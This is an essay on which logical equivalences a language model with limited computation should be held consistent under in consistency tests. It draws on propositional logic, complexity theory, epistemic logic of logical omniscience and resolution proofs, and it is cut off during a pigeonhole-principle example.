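# Which logical equivalences a language model with limited computation should be held consistent under

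## The question and the logic it needs

A consistency test checks whether a language model gives the same answer to two forms of a question that should have the same answer. Many testers use logically equivalent statements, meaning statements that are both true or both false in every possible case. Some equivalences are obvious, but others are too hard for even a group of mathematicians to establish, and a model has limited computation for each answer. Anyone who builds or judges such a test therefore has to decide which equivalences a model should be held to. Three pairs of questions show how widely the difficulty varies.

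Someone might ask two questions about a back yard: "Is it true that if it is raining, the ground is wet?" and "Is it true that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining?" The if-statement in the second question is the contrapositive of the one in the first, which means it swaps the two halves and negates both.

Suppose an island has a bridge, a ferry and a tunnel. The statement "the bridge is closed, and the ferry or the tunnel is open" is equivalent to "the bridge is closed and the ferry is open, or the bridge is closed and the tunnel is open". This follows from the distributive law, which works like multiplying out a bracket in algebra.

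Suppose a school has two rule books for its timetable, one blue and one red, which set conditions on the same 60 yes-or-no choices. The rules look nothing alike, but they permit exactly the same timetables. The questions "Does the blue book permit a timetable that leaves Friday afternoon free?" and "Does the red book permit one?" therefore have the same answer.

In all three examples (the yard, the island and the school), a model that answers yes to one question and no to its equivalent has given at least one wrong answer. The three mistakes have the same form but are not equally easy to catch. A person would catch the one about the rain on rereading and the one about the bridge by working it out on paper, but could use both rule books for years without noticing that they agree.

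### What a consistency test is for

The attraction of these tests is that they need no answer key. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form. If some relation $P$ holds among the inputs, then some relation $Q$ must hold among the right answers, so for any two inputs $a$ and $b$ a consistent model $f$ obeys the rule

$$\text{if } P(a, b), \text{ then } Q(f(a), f(b)).$$

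For the pairs above, $P$ is "these two statements are equivalent" and $Q$ is "the two answers match". If a reformulation negates the original, $Q$ becomes "the two answers are opposite". The tester does not need to know whether the ground is wet. Fluri and colleagues had in mind models that outperform their judges, as chess engines do. A person who cannot grade either of two answers from such a model may still see that they cannot both be right.

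Consistency tests are also practical because they don't need labelled answers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LGMT* that labelling right answers by hand is expensive, a difficulty software engineers call the test oracle problem, and that a model may have memorised a published benchmark during training. In their example, they give the premises that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, and ask whether it follows that Tweety can fly. They then replace "all birds can fly" with the logically equivalent "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A model that accepts one argument and rejects the other has made a mistake, whether or not all birds can actually fly.

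When a model violates an equivalence, at least one of its answers is wrong, though the violation doesn't show which. Passing shows much less, since a model that says yes to everything passes every pair of this kind. High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions each and found that GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, but its family-level consistency was only 60.3%. Some disagreement is due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) allows for this by comparing the disagreement between equivalent forms with a baseline for random variation. The models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of items, roughly 20 percentage points above that baseline.

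### Statements, tables and clauses

A proposition, or statement, is a sentence that can be true or false. Propositional logic treats each simple statement as a unit with no inner parts, represents it by a letter (a variable), and combines letters into formulas using "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\to$). A formula's truth depends only on the truth of its letters. A truth table has one row for each combination of true and false for the letters, and shows the formula's value in each row. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines two formulas as logically equivalent when they have the same value in every row.

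The yard needs four rows. Logicians count "if it rains, the ground is wet" as false in just one of them, where it rains and the ground is dry, and the contrapositive fails in that row and no other. The island needs eight. Write $A$ for "the bridge is closed", $B$ for "the ferry is open" and $C$ for "the tunnel is open":

| A | B | C | $A \land (B \lor C)$ | $(A \land B) \lor (A \land C)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
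| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | T | F | T | T |
| T | F | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | F | F |
| F | T | T | F | F |
| F | T | F | F | F |
| F | F | T | F | F |
| F | F | F | F | F |

The last two columns match, so the two formulas are equivalent. A tautology is a formula that is true in every row, such as $P \lor \neg P$. Two formulas $A$ and $B$ are equivalent exactly when "$A$ if and only if $B$" is a tautology.

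Computer scientists mostly work with formulas in a standard shape. A literal is a letter or its negation. A clause is a string of literals joined by "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form is a string of clauses joined by "and". Here is one with three clauses:

$$(p_1 \lor p_2 \lor p_3) \land (\neg p_1 \lor p_2 \lor \neg p_3) \land (p_1 \lor \neg p_2 \lor \neg p_3)$$

A formula is satisfiable if at least one row makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. This one is satisfiable because every clause contains a true literal when $p_1$ and $p_2$ are true, whatever $p_3$ is. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a given formula is satisfiable. When every clause has exactly three literals, the problem is called 3-SAT.

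We can turn the question of whether two formulas are equivalent into a question about satisfiability by writing a third formula that is true exactly when the two disagree. The two are equivalent if and only if the third is unsatisfiable.

### From eight rows to a billion billion

Each extra letter doubles the table, so $n$ letters need $2^n$ rows. Three letters need 8 rows, and sixty need about $10^{18}$. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need more than 36 years to check the table for sixty letters.

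Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares a gap of this size to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theorists classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the problem. Polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, which gives 3,600 steps at $n = 60$, counts as efficient. Exponential growth, such as $2^n$, counts as inefficient. This distinction is crude, and Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster than one taking $n^{10000}$ on any input that arises in practice. He defends the distinction because polynomial algorithms have usually turned out to be fast in practice and exponential ones slow.

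Three classes of yes-or-no problem follow from this:

- P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time. One member is 2-SAT, in which every clause has two literals.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time, however hard it was to find. SAT belongs here, because a satisfying row is a certificate.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.

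Equivalence belongs to coNP because a single truth-table row on which two formulas differ proves that they are not equivalent, and that row can be checked quickly. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. Equivalence is also coNP-complete, because a formula is a tautology exactly when it is equivalent to $P \lor \neg P$. Equivalent formulas have no differing row, and whether their equivalence always has some other short certificate depends on whether NP equals coNP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists this among the field's fundamental open problems, alongside whether P equals NP, and says most researchers expect the answer to be no.

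The figure of $10^{18}$ for the school timetable comes from using a truth table, and other methods can be much faster. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument with six letters whose table would have 64 rows and 1,408 entries, then proves it valid in 18 lines. SAT solvers, which are programs that rule out whole blocks of rows at a time, can handle much larger problems. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports that a solver called MiniSat settled 1,600 random 3-SAT formulas of 75 variables each, where a table for one formula would have more than $10^{22}$ rows. So a particular pair of rule books may be easy for the right program to compare. But no known method is fast for every pair, and MiniSat's results don't carry over to a model answering in prose without a solver.

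Until October 2026 it was also common to assume that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The exponential time hypothesis put this precisely: there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. It is false. OpenAI published a refutation, and so did Anthropic, in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Lance Fortnow, writing on a theory blog in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's running time as, up to a polynomial factor,

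$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

That is still far from polynomial, and Fortnow adds that the algorithm brings nothing new for NP problems such as the Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It also changes nothing for 60 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit in a computer's memory. A tester can no longer say that SAT is believed to need exponential time, but can still say that no one knows a polynomial method.

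### Paraphrase, equivalence and the same answer

Researchers use the word "consistency" for tests built on three different relations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Two sentences are paraphrases if they mean the same thing in ordinary language. "Callisto orbits Jupiter" and "Jupiter is orbited by Callisto" are paraphrases, and so are "It is raining" and "Il pleut". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords questions and counts conflicting answers, which it finds in up to 47% of its sets of rewordings. Propositional logic can't determine whether two sentences are paraphrases, because it represents each simple statement as a single letter and ignores the statement's internal structure. Somebody who knows the language has to decide that both sentences about Callisto should get the same letter.

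A tester can get that decision wrong. "My car has four wheels" implies that I own a car. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "car" in the premise is replaced with "vehicle", which a thesaurus might list as a synonym. The conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle might be a quad bike. The model correctly changed its answer to "unknown", but a test that treated the swap as a harmless rewording would have marked that answer as a fault.

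Two statements are logically equivalent when they have the same truth value in every case, even if nobody would call one a paraphrase of the other. The formula $R \to ((P \to Q) \lor \neg(R \to Q))$ is a tautology, though it takes a minute to see, and so it is equivalent to $P \lor \neg P$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls concepts that distinguish between equivalent statements hyperintensional. Knowledge is the standard example. If your neighbour Mike is in fact Jack the Ripper, then on the usual philosophical account of names "Mike is Jack the Ripper" is necessarily true, just as "Mike is Mike" is, but you can know the second without knowing the first. This matters for testing because a model may fully understand both statements in a pair and still not know that they must have the same truth value.

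The weakest of the three relations is having the same answer to a problem. For example, the formula with three clauses above can be translated into a drawing. The drawing has a triangle for each clause, with corners labeled by the clause's literals, and a line joins any two corners whose labels contradict each other, such as $p_1$ and $\neg p_1$. The formula is satisfiable exactly when one can pick three corners with no line between any two of them. Here one can pick $p_1$ from the first triangle, $p_2$ from the second, and $p_1$ from the third. The same method works for any number of clauses. The drawing shares only the answer to this one question with the formula, so the two are not equivalent in the sense of the truth table. Even two formulas that share this answer can disagree in every row, as $P$ and $\neg P$ do, though both are satisfiable.

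Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this sort, translating formulas into a graph problem called Vertex Cover and into a puzzle about packing boxes. Most of their models gave matching verdicts on more than 80% of instances, but many of the models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which produces agreement without any reasoning. The translations also show that recognising when two questions must have the same answer is separate from answering either. Someone who knows how the translation works can see at once that the graph and the formula must get the same verdict, even if they can't work out what it is.

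### The candidate standards

A tester could hold a model to one of four standards. The first is consistency under every equivalence, so that the rain, bridge and timetable examples all count as faults. This would require what philosophers call logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows. The second is consistency under only those equivalences that take little computation to recognize, which would probably fault the model on the rain and the bridge but excuse it on the timetable. The third counts all three failures but gives more weight to those that would have taken less work to avoid. The fourth requires only accuracy, so the tester marks each answer right or wrong and adds no separate penalty when answers to equivalent questions disagree.

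## Which inconsistencies are a fault in a reasoner with limits

Long before anyone tested language models, philosophers had a theory of knowledge that required reasoners to be consistent under every logical equivalence. Most of them saw this requirement as a flaw, and their attempts to fix it produced most of the standards a tester can choose from today.

### Knowing everything equivalent to what one knows

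The theory goes back to 1962, when the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed analysing knowledge using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent hasn't ruled out. If you haven't looked outside, it is raining in some of the worlds you haven't ruled out and dry in others, so you don't know whether it is raining.

If $A$ and $B$ are equivalent, they are true in the same worlds. So if $A$ is true in all your remaining worlds, $B$ is too, and you know $B$. A teacher who knew that a timetable satisfied the school's blue rule book would know at once that it satisfied the red one. The teacher would also know every tautology, however long, because tautologies are true in every world. The theory thus assumes logical omniscience. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, called this assumption "obviously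 mistaken" and acknowledged that it seemed a grave objection to the whole approach. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, point out that a logically omniscient agent who knew the rules of chess would know a strategy that never loses, and that one given the product of two very large primes would know the primes.

Artemov and Kuznets list six forms of omniscience, which they take from a standard textbook:

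| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid formulas | If $A$ is a theorem, the agent knows $A$. |
| Closure under logical implication | If $B$ follows from $A$, an agent that knows $A$ knows $B$. |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If $A$ and $B$ follow from each other, an agent that knows $A$ knows $B$. |
| Closure under valid implication | If $A \to B$ is a theorem, an agent that knows $A$ knows $B$. |
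| Closure under material implication | An agent that knows $A$ and knows $A \to B$ knows $B$. |
| Closure under conjunction | An agent that knows $A$ and knows $B$ knows $A \land B$. |

Closure under material implication and closure under conjunction each describe a single step of reasoning, but the other four depend on logical facts that might take any amount of work to establish.

Closure under equivalence is the form that matters for consistency tests, and it requires more than ignoring differences in wording. Neighbourhood semantics, a family of models, keeps this form and drops most of the others. An agent in such a model that knows $P \lor \neg P$ still knows every tautology, because all tautologies are equivalent. Artemov and Kuznets observe that the model therefore can't explain why an adult can master tic-tac-toe but no one has mastered chess.

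An agent whose knowledge is closed under equivalence is fully omniscient again if we add one small assumption, that it knows each half of any "and" statement it knows. If $B$ follows from $A$, then $A$ is equivalent to $A \land B$. An agent that knows $A$ therefore knows $A \land B$, and so knows $B$. So if a tester requires a model to be consistent under all equivalences and to accept each half of any "and" statement it accepts, the tester is requiring it to accept every consequence of what it accepts.

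### The ideal and the minimum

No real reasoner meets this requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes two responses. Some theorists change the standard to suit limited agents, while others keep it and record how agents fail to meet it.

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, holds that ideal rationality requires certainty about every logical truth and equal confidence in any two equivalent statements, so any logical ignorance or error falls short of the ideal. People ordinarily judge one another by more relaxed standards, which allow for human limits. A teacher who used both rule books for years without noticing that they agree would fall short of the ideal but needn't be irrational in the ordinary sense. The ideal doesn't have to require an opinion on every statement, because one can restate it as a condition on the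 opinions an agent holds.

Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact is also an ideal one can approach, yet nobody thinks ignorance of distant facts makes a person less rational. Smithies replies by imagining a demon that makes false things seem true. You could be badly wrong about the world around you because of the demon and still be perfectly rational, but if it made contradictions seem true to you, it would have damaged your rationality.

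I think a tester should accept this for simple logic but doubt that it extends much further. The demon's victim believes that contradictions are true, or that "A and B" can be false when both halves are true. The example involves no long calculation, and Smithies grants that people don't always regard a failure of omniscience as irrational. The mistake about the rain and the mistake about the timetable are also both departures from the ideal standard, so the tester still has to decide which of them to hold against a model.

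*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) sets a standard that requires some inference but not perfect logic, starting from the way people predict each other. Sherlock Holmes has a smoke bomb thrown into a house, correctly expecting his opponent to run to a hidden photograph. His prediction works only if the opponent draws some inferences from what they believe. Holmes could not make it under what Cherniak calls the assent theory, on which a person believes whatever they would affirm and need not infer anything from it. He also could not make it if having beliefs required perfect logic, because then nobody would have any. Every human has limited time and capacity, which Cherniak calls the finitary predicament, and a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would still be in the same predicament.

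Cherniak's condition lies between these extremes. An agent with beliefs and desires must make "some but not necessarily all" of the sound inferences that seem useful to it. Someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they are standing below the dam should conclude that they need to leave. An agent that only inferred "p and p", then "p and p and p", would reason soundly but fail the condition, because those inferences are useless.

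Cherniak's condition rules out the two extremes, but it doesn't give test builders a pass mark. Cherniak is asking how much logic a creature needs in order to have beliefs at all, and a model could meet that requirement and still reason poorly. Since the condition requires only some inferences, no single failure violates it. Cherniak does contribute the idea that a standard for limited agents applies to their overall performance.

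### Describing a limited reasoner

Logicians have built several models of agents that don't know everything equivalent to what they know. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four approaches:

- In the syntactic approach, the model simply lists the formulas the agent knows.
- In the awareness approach, the agent knows a formula if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of it.
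- In algorithmic knowledge, the agent runs a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?", and knows the formulas that get a "yes".
- In the impossible-worlds approach, the agent may consider worlds that break the laws of logic, such as one where $A$ is true and an equivalent $B$ is not.

All four approaches allow for ignorance, and their basic versions set no limit on it. Halpern and Pucella give a theorem that, for any finite set of formulas, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those formulas. The basic versions therefore impose no laws on knowledge, and an agent may know "A and B" without knowing "A". Such a model can record how a language model behaves, but a tester can't use it to decide which behaviour is a fault.

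In the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, if the agent must consider at least one logically possible world, then everything it knows is true together in that world. It may still know $A$ and have no view about an equivalent $B$, but it can't know both $A$ and $\neg B$, however hard the equivalence is to prove. Requiring that an agent's beliefs describe some way things could be sounds like common sense, but it means a limited agent must avoid contradictions as completely as an ideal reasoner would.

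In awareness models, a reasoner can also be excused for missing an equivalence because it lacks a concept, even if the proof is short. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III knew whether England could avoid a war with France. The statement "England can avoid war with France" is equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it can't". William could not consider the longer statement because he had no concept of nuclear war, but anyone who has the concept can quickly see the equivalence. A tester who adds new subject matter to one statement in a test pair is therefore partly testing whether the model has the concepts.

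Stalnaker hoped to keep the possible-worlds model by treating logical ignorance as ignorance about what sentences mean, and by treating the mind as made of parts that don't share all their information. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that this fails.

### Omniscience as infeasibility

Artemov and Kuznets object that the models above treat knowledge as something an agent either has or lacks. They propose measuring how hard it would be for the agent to obtain the knowledge and comparing that with the size of the claim that the agent has it.

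The tests apply to a formal system that contains statements of the form "$F$ is known". If $S$ is such a statement, $|S|$ is its size. A computer can check the system's proofs in polynomial time.

- Weak test: there is a polynomial $P$ such that, for every valid $S$, the system has a proof of $F$ whose size is at most $P(|S|)$.
- Strong test: there is a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that, given any valid $S$, constructs a proof of $F$ in the system.

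If a system passes the weak test, a reasonably short proof is guaranteed to exist. Passing the strong test also guarantees that the agent could find it.

Ordinary epistemic logics write "$F$ is known" as $\Box F$, which is one symbol longer than $F$. Artemov and Kuznets consider any such logic that agrees with classical propositional logic about formulas without the box, and in which $\Box F$ is a theorem exactly when $F$ is. They measure size by the number of symbols. These logics fail the weak test unless every tautology has a proof of polynomial size, which would imply NP = coNP. They fail the strong test unless an algorithm can find those proofs in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

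Artemov and Kuznets fix this by making the claim of knowledge carry more information. They replace $\Box F$ with $\Box_n F$, which means that $n$ steps are enough to learn $F$, and count $n$ towards the size of the claim. The resulting logic passes the weak test if we measure a proof by its number of lines. It passes the strong test if the claim also records how the steps fit together and which axioms they use. They contrast Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement never helped anyone to know it was true, with the computer-readable proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which contains everything a suitable program needs to check the result.

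These are tests of a logic, and nobody can run them on a language model. But they support a principle testers can use, that the consistency we should expect of a reasoner depends on what it has been given. A model given only the two rule books may need an enormous search to find out whether they agree. If it is also given a proof that they agree, it only has to check the proof.

However, polynomial bounds can't settle whether a model should be held consistent on one particular pair. Aaronson notes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take something like $10^{60}$ steps, which counts as polynomial because it is a constant. He also discusses the difficulty for a related proposal, on which knowing something means having a fast method for a whole family of questions. The question "is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "is this large number composite?", which people find hard,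 and also to the family "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. A person will answer quickly if they notice the zero. Likewise, a test pair that seems to need a lot of computation may have a shortcut, and the tester has to look for one before excusing a failure.

A tester therefore needs numbers, including a budget for how much work the model should be able to do on a pair. *The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki, 2022) builds a logic in which each use of an inference rule uses up a set amount of the agent's limited capacity. Suppose a reasoner has 5 units. Inferring "the ground is wet" from "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "it is raining" takes 1 unit, while inferring from the same conditional and a dry ground that it is not raining takes 2. The reasoner can make the second inference twice and the first once before it must stop. Solaki makes the amounts unequal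 because experiments show that people find the second inference harder. Whether language models do too would need to be tested separately.

### Why cheap steps add up

Requiring a model never to fail an equivalence that takes little computation amounts to holding it to the ideal standard, even if the tester excuses failures on equivalences that exceed a computation budget.

One can prove two formulas equivalent by writing a chain of formulas from one to the other, where each step applies a simple law such as the distributive law. If a model answers yes or no to every formula and never gives different answers to neighbours in the chain, it must give the same answer to the first and last formulas, even if the chain has a million steps. So a model that is consistent across every simple step is also consistent across every equivalence that such steps can prove.

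In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper prove the corresponding result for beliefs. They call a consequence trivial if the agent can reach it within $n$ applications of its rules. For any $n \geq 1$, an agent that believes every trivial consequence of its beliefs believes everything its rules can derive from them. An agent that is not logically omniscient must therefore fail to believe some trivial consequence of its beliefs.

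The philosopher Mark Jago accepts this and calls such lapses "epistemic oversights". To avoid portraying the agent as incompetent, he holds that it is never determinate which trivial consequence the agent has missed. Bjerring and Skipper's counterexample is a simple machine that believes $p_1$, $p_1 \to p_2$, $p_2 \to p_3$ and so on, and can apply a rule only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is $p_2$, so if it has missed one, it has missed $p_2$. For testing, they seem to be right, since a tester can ask a model about every formula in a chain and see where the answer changes.

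Their own solution requires a competent agent to be able to infer any one of the trivial consequences of its beliefs when asked, though it need not already believe them. An agent that can reach $p$ in one step and $p \to q$ in two can reach $q$ in four, because combining them takes one more step. Distant consequences therefore take more steps to reach than trivial ones, so the agent can be competent without being omniscient.

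This works for beliefs, but it doesn't justify the simple rule for test pairs. Suppose $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ form a chain of single steps, and a reasoner believes $A_0$ and can take one step when asked a question. It says yes when asked about $A_1$. If it is then asked about $A_2$ in a new conversation, it again has only $A_0$ to start from, so it needs two steps and may say no. It can therefore meet Bjerring and Skipper's condition and still give different answers to $A_1$ and $A_2$, which are one step apart. If the tester had asked both questions in the same conversation, the reasoner could have reached $A_2$ in one step from its answer about $A_1$.

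The way out is to tolerate a small rate of failure. Suppose a model's answer flips with probability $p$ at each link, independently of the other links. The two ends disagree when the number of flips is odd, and for a chain of $n$ links the probability of this is

$$d_n = \frac{1 - (1 - 2p)^n}{2}.$$

| Links in the chain | Ends disagree, $p$ = 1% | Ends disagree, $p$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
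| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 43% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 43% |

At a flip rate of 1%, a model that looks almost perfect on single steps is close to guessing after 100 of them. A standard that lets up to 1% of one-step pairs fail is therefore coherent, and it allows failures on pairs that take a lot of computation to link. If no one-step pair may fail, a model that answers everything can't fail on those harder pairs either. A standard that covers only pairs needing little computation makes sense as a tolerated violation rate, which is the share of test pairs whose answers don't stand in the required relation.

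Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A model that mishandles double negation will do so wherever it occurs, and two flips in its answer along a chain can cancel out. Whether or not failures are independent, the ends of a chain can't disagree more often than its links do in total. If a model gives different answers at the two ends of 30% of ten-link chains, its links must fail at an average rate of at least 3%. Frequent failures on pairs whose equivalence takes a moderate amount of computation to recognize are therefore evidence of failures on pairs that take little, and the tester can look for those directly.

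The argument from chains assumes that the model can read every formula in the chain, but some chains pass through formulas that are far too long. Take 60 brackets, each of the form "$a$ or $b$" with its own pair of letters, joined by "and". Multiplying them out with the distributive law gives $2^{60}$ terms, or about a billion billion. No tester can ask about that formula, so a model's consistency on the readable links doesn't establish that it is consistent between the two ends of the chain. Another chain might be short and readable throughout, but nobody knows whether such a chain always exists. If every equivalence had a chain of polynomial length through formulas of polynomial size, the chain would serve as a short certificate of the equivalence, and NP would equal coNP.

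The argument also assumes that the model always answers yes or no. Suppose it may abstain, and its answers along a chain are "yes", "yes", "don't know", "don't know", "no". The first and last answers contradict each other, although no two adjacent answers do. A tester can restore the argument by counting "yes" next to "don't know" as a failure, but this penalises a model for abstaining when it hasn't worked out the answer.

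Bjerring proves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that an inconsistent reasoner can avoid blatant inconsistencies only by abstaining on some statements. If a reasoner accepts or rejects every statement and its opinions are inconsistent, they include a blatant inconsistency, such as accepting $A$ and $A \to B$ while rejecting $B$. This is because a complete set of opinions without blatant inconsistencies follows the truth tables for "not" and "if … then" at every level. The opinions therefore match a single row of the truth table, where equivalent statements have the same value.

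This proof needs no chain or long formulas. Suppose a model says yes to "the bridge is closed, and the ferry or the tunnel is open" and no to the multiplied-out version. The tester can ask about the three simple statements and three smaller compounds they contain. Whatever the model says, its answers will break the truth table for "and" or "or" somewhere. The same method would work for asking whether last year's timetable satisfied each rule book, using the 60 choices and the parts of the rules. But a model that has never seen that timetable should say it doesn't know the 60 choices, and then the method won't expose an inconsistency.

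Bjerring thinks the most promising way to describe an agent that is competent but not omniscient is to let its opinions be incomplete, though not too incomplete. An agent that accepts "A and B" but says it has no idea whether "A" is true is hardly competent. For the same reason, a model shouldn't be able to pass a consistency test by abstaining on everything.

### Three different faults

Suppose a school's assistant program says that the blue rule book permits a free Friday afternoon and the red one doesn't. The program might have any of three faults, and we should judge each differently.

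A language model is at fault, however limited its computation, if it says in the same conversation that the blue book permits a free Friday and that it doesn't. Spotting this contradiction only requires comparing a statement with its negation. Solaki's agents can't believe both statements, and Bjerring lets even a limited agent reject the pair without taking a step of reasoning. Opposite answers to the same question in separate conversations are a weaker sign of a fault, because they may come from chance variation in the model's output.

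Alternatively, the model may have failed to notice that the two books are equivalent. Whether that is a fault depends on how much computation it would take to notice. If the books differ only in the order of their rules, the failure is a fault under any reasonable limit on computation. If the only known proof would take longer than the model could ever run, the inconsistency is weak evidence about the quality of its reasoning. One of its two answers is still wrong, and a test of accuracy should count it as an error.

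Finally, the model might leave its answers unreconciled after being shown a proof that the books agree. It no longer has to find a proof, only check one, and the computation this takes grows only polynomially with the proof's length. If the model has enough computation for that check, the original difficulty of the equivalence no longer justifies the inconsistency. The model can resolve it by changing either answer, or by withdrawing both and answering "I don't know". It can also reject the proof if it can identify a step that fails. A tester who scores reconciliation has to include some flawed proofs, to detect models that accept anything labelled a proof without checking it.

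## How hard an equivalence is to prove

A tester who wants to excuse a model for missing some equivalences has to measure how much work each one takes to prove. Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, offers a measure that applies to a single pair of formulas, but the same pair can have a short proof under some rules of proof and require an extremely long one under others.

### From two formulas to one contradiction

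Two formulas $F$ and $G$ are equivalent exactly when the formula for their disagreement,

$$(F \land \neg G) \lor (G \land \neg F)$$

is unsatisfiable. Logicians call a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable a refutation. We can therefore take the cost of an equivalence to be the length of the shortest refutation of this formula. In practice one refutes the two halves separately and adds up the lengths.

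Length means little until someone fixes what counts as a proof. In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave a very general definition. A proof system is a checking program $V$ that takes a formula $\varphi$ and a string $\pi$, runs in time polynomial in their combined length, and obeys the rule

$$\varphi \text{ is a tautology if and only if } V(\varphi, \pi) \text{ accepts for some } \pi.$$

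So every tautology has a proof, and no other formula does. A refutation fits the definition because refuting a formula amounts to proving its negation. The definition puts no limit on the length of $\pi$, so even a completed truth table counts as a proof. Its checker recomputes each row, which takes time polynomial in the table's length, though the table is exponentially longer than the formula.

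Cook and Reckhow then asked whether any proof system gives every tautology a short proof, meaning one whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the formula. They showed that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP. If one exists, its short proofs are certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time, so recognising tautologies is in NP. That problem is coNP-complete, so all of coNP is in NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" shows that all of NP is in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then every tautology has a short certificate, and the program that checks the certificates is such a proof system.

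If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, every proof system, including those not yet invented, has tautologies with no short proof. A tester's choice of rules would then affect which equivalences need long proofs, but no set of rules would give them all short ones.

### A refutation in full

Resolution, the system underlying most modern SAT solvers, has a single rule. From the clauses $K \lor x$ and $L \lor \neg x$, where $K$ and $L$ are any strings of literals, we can derive $K \lor L$. If both clauses are true, then $K$ must be true when $x is false and $L$ must be true when $x$ is true, so $K \lor L$ is true either way. A refutation ends when it reaches the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true.

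In the island example, $A$ is "the bridge is closed", $B$ is "the ferry is open" and $C$ is "the tunnel is open". Let $F$ be $A \land (B \lor C)$ and $G$ be its multiplied-out version, $(A \land B) \lor (A \land C)$. To refute "$F$ and not $G$", we start with two clauses from $F$ and two from not $G$.

| Line | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | $F$ |
| 2 | $B \lor C$ | $F$ |
| 3 | $\neg A \lor \neg B$ | not $G$ |
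| 4 | $\neg A \lor \neg C$ | not $G$ |
| 5 | $\neg B$ | lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | $\neg C$ | lines 1 and 4 |
| 7 | $C$ | lines 2 and 5 |
| 8 | empty | lines 6 and 7 |

That took four uses of the rule. "$G$ and not $F$" is more trouble, because $G$ is not a string of clauses, and multiplying it out to get clauses would use the distributive law, which is the equivalence we are trying to prove. The usual way round this is to introduce new letters for the parts. Let $X$ stand for $A \land B$, $Y$ for $A \land C$ and $Z$ for $B \lor C$. The starting clauses are then

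$$X \lor Y,\quad \neg X \lor A,\quad \neg X \lor B,\quad \neg Y \lor A,\quad \neg Y \lor C,\quad \neg A \lor \neg Z,\quad \neg B \lor Z,\quad \neg C \lor Z.$$

Nine more uses of the rule give $X \lor A$, $A$, $\neg Z$, $\neg B$, $\neg C$, $\neg X$, $\neg Y$, $Y$ and the empty clause, in that order. Proving the whole equivalence this way takes 13 steps. The equivalence between "if it is raining, the ground is wet" and its contrapositive takes four, two for each half, because both statements become the same clause, $\neg R \lor W$.

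Every unsatisfiable set of clauses has a resolution refutation. With $n$ letters, at most $2^n - 1$ steps are needed, because each row of the truth table makes some clause false, and the rows can be merged by eliminating one letter at a time. Resolution usually needs far fewer steps, but for some formulas the number of steps must grow exponentially.

### Eight pupils and seven lockers

Suppose a school has seven lockers and eight pupils. "Every pupil has a locker" is equivalent to "every pupil has a locker, and at least two pupils share one". People can see this quickly by counting.

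To put the pair to a resolution prover, write $p_{i,j}$ for "pupil $i$ has locker $j$". If the two statements disagreed, every pupil would have a locker and no two would share. That takes one clause per pupil, listing the lockers the pupil might have, and one clause for each pair of pupils and each locker, forbidding them to share it. With $n$ lockers and $n+1$ pupils there are $n(n+1)$ letters, and the number of clauses is

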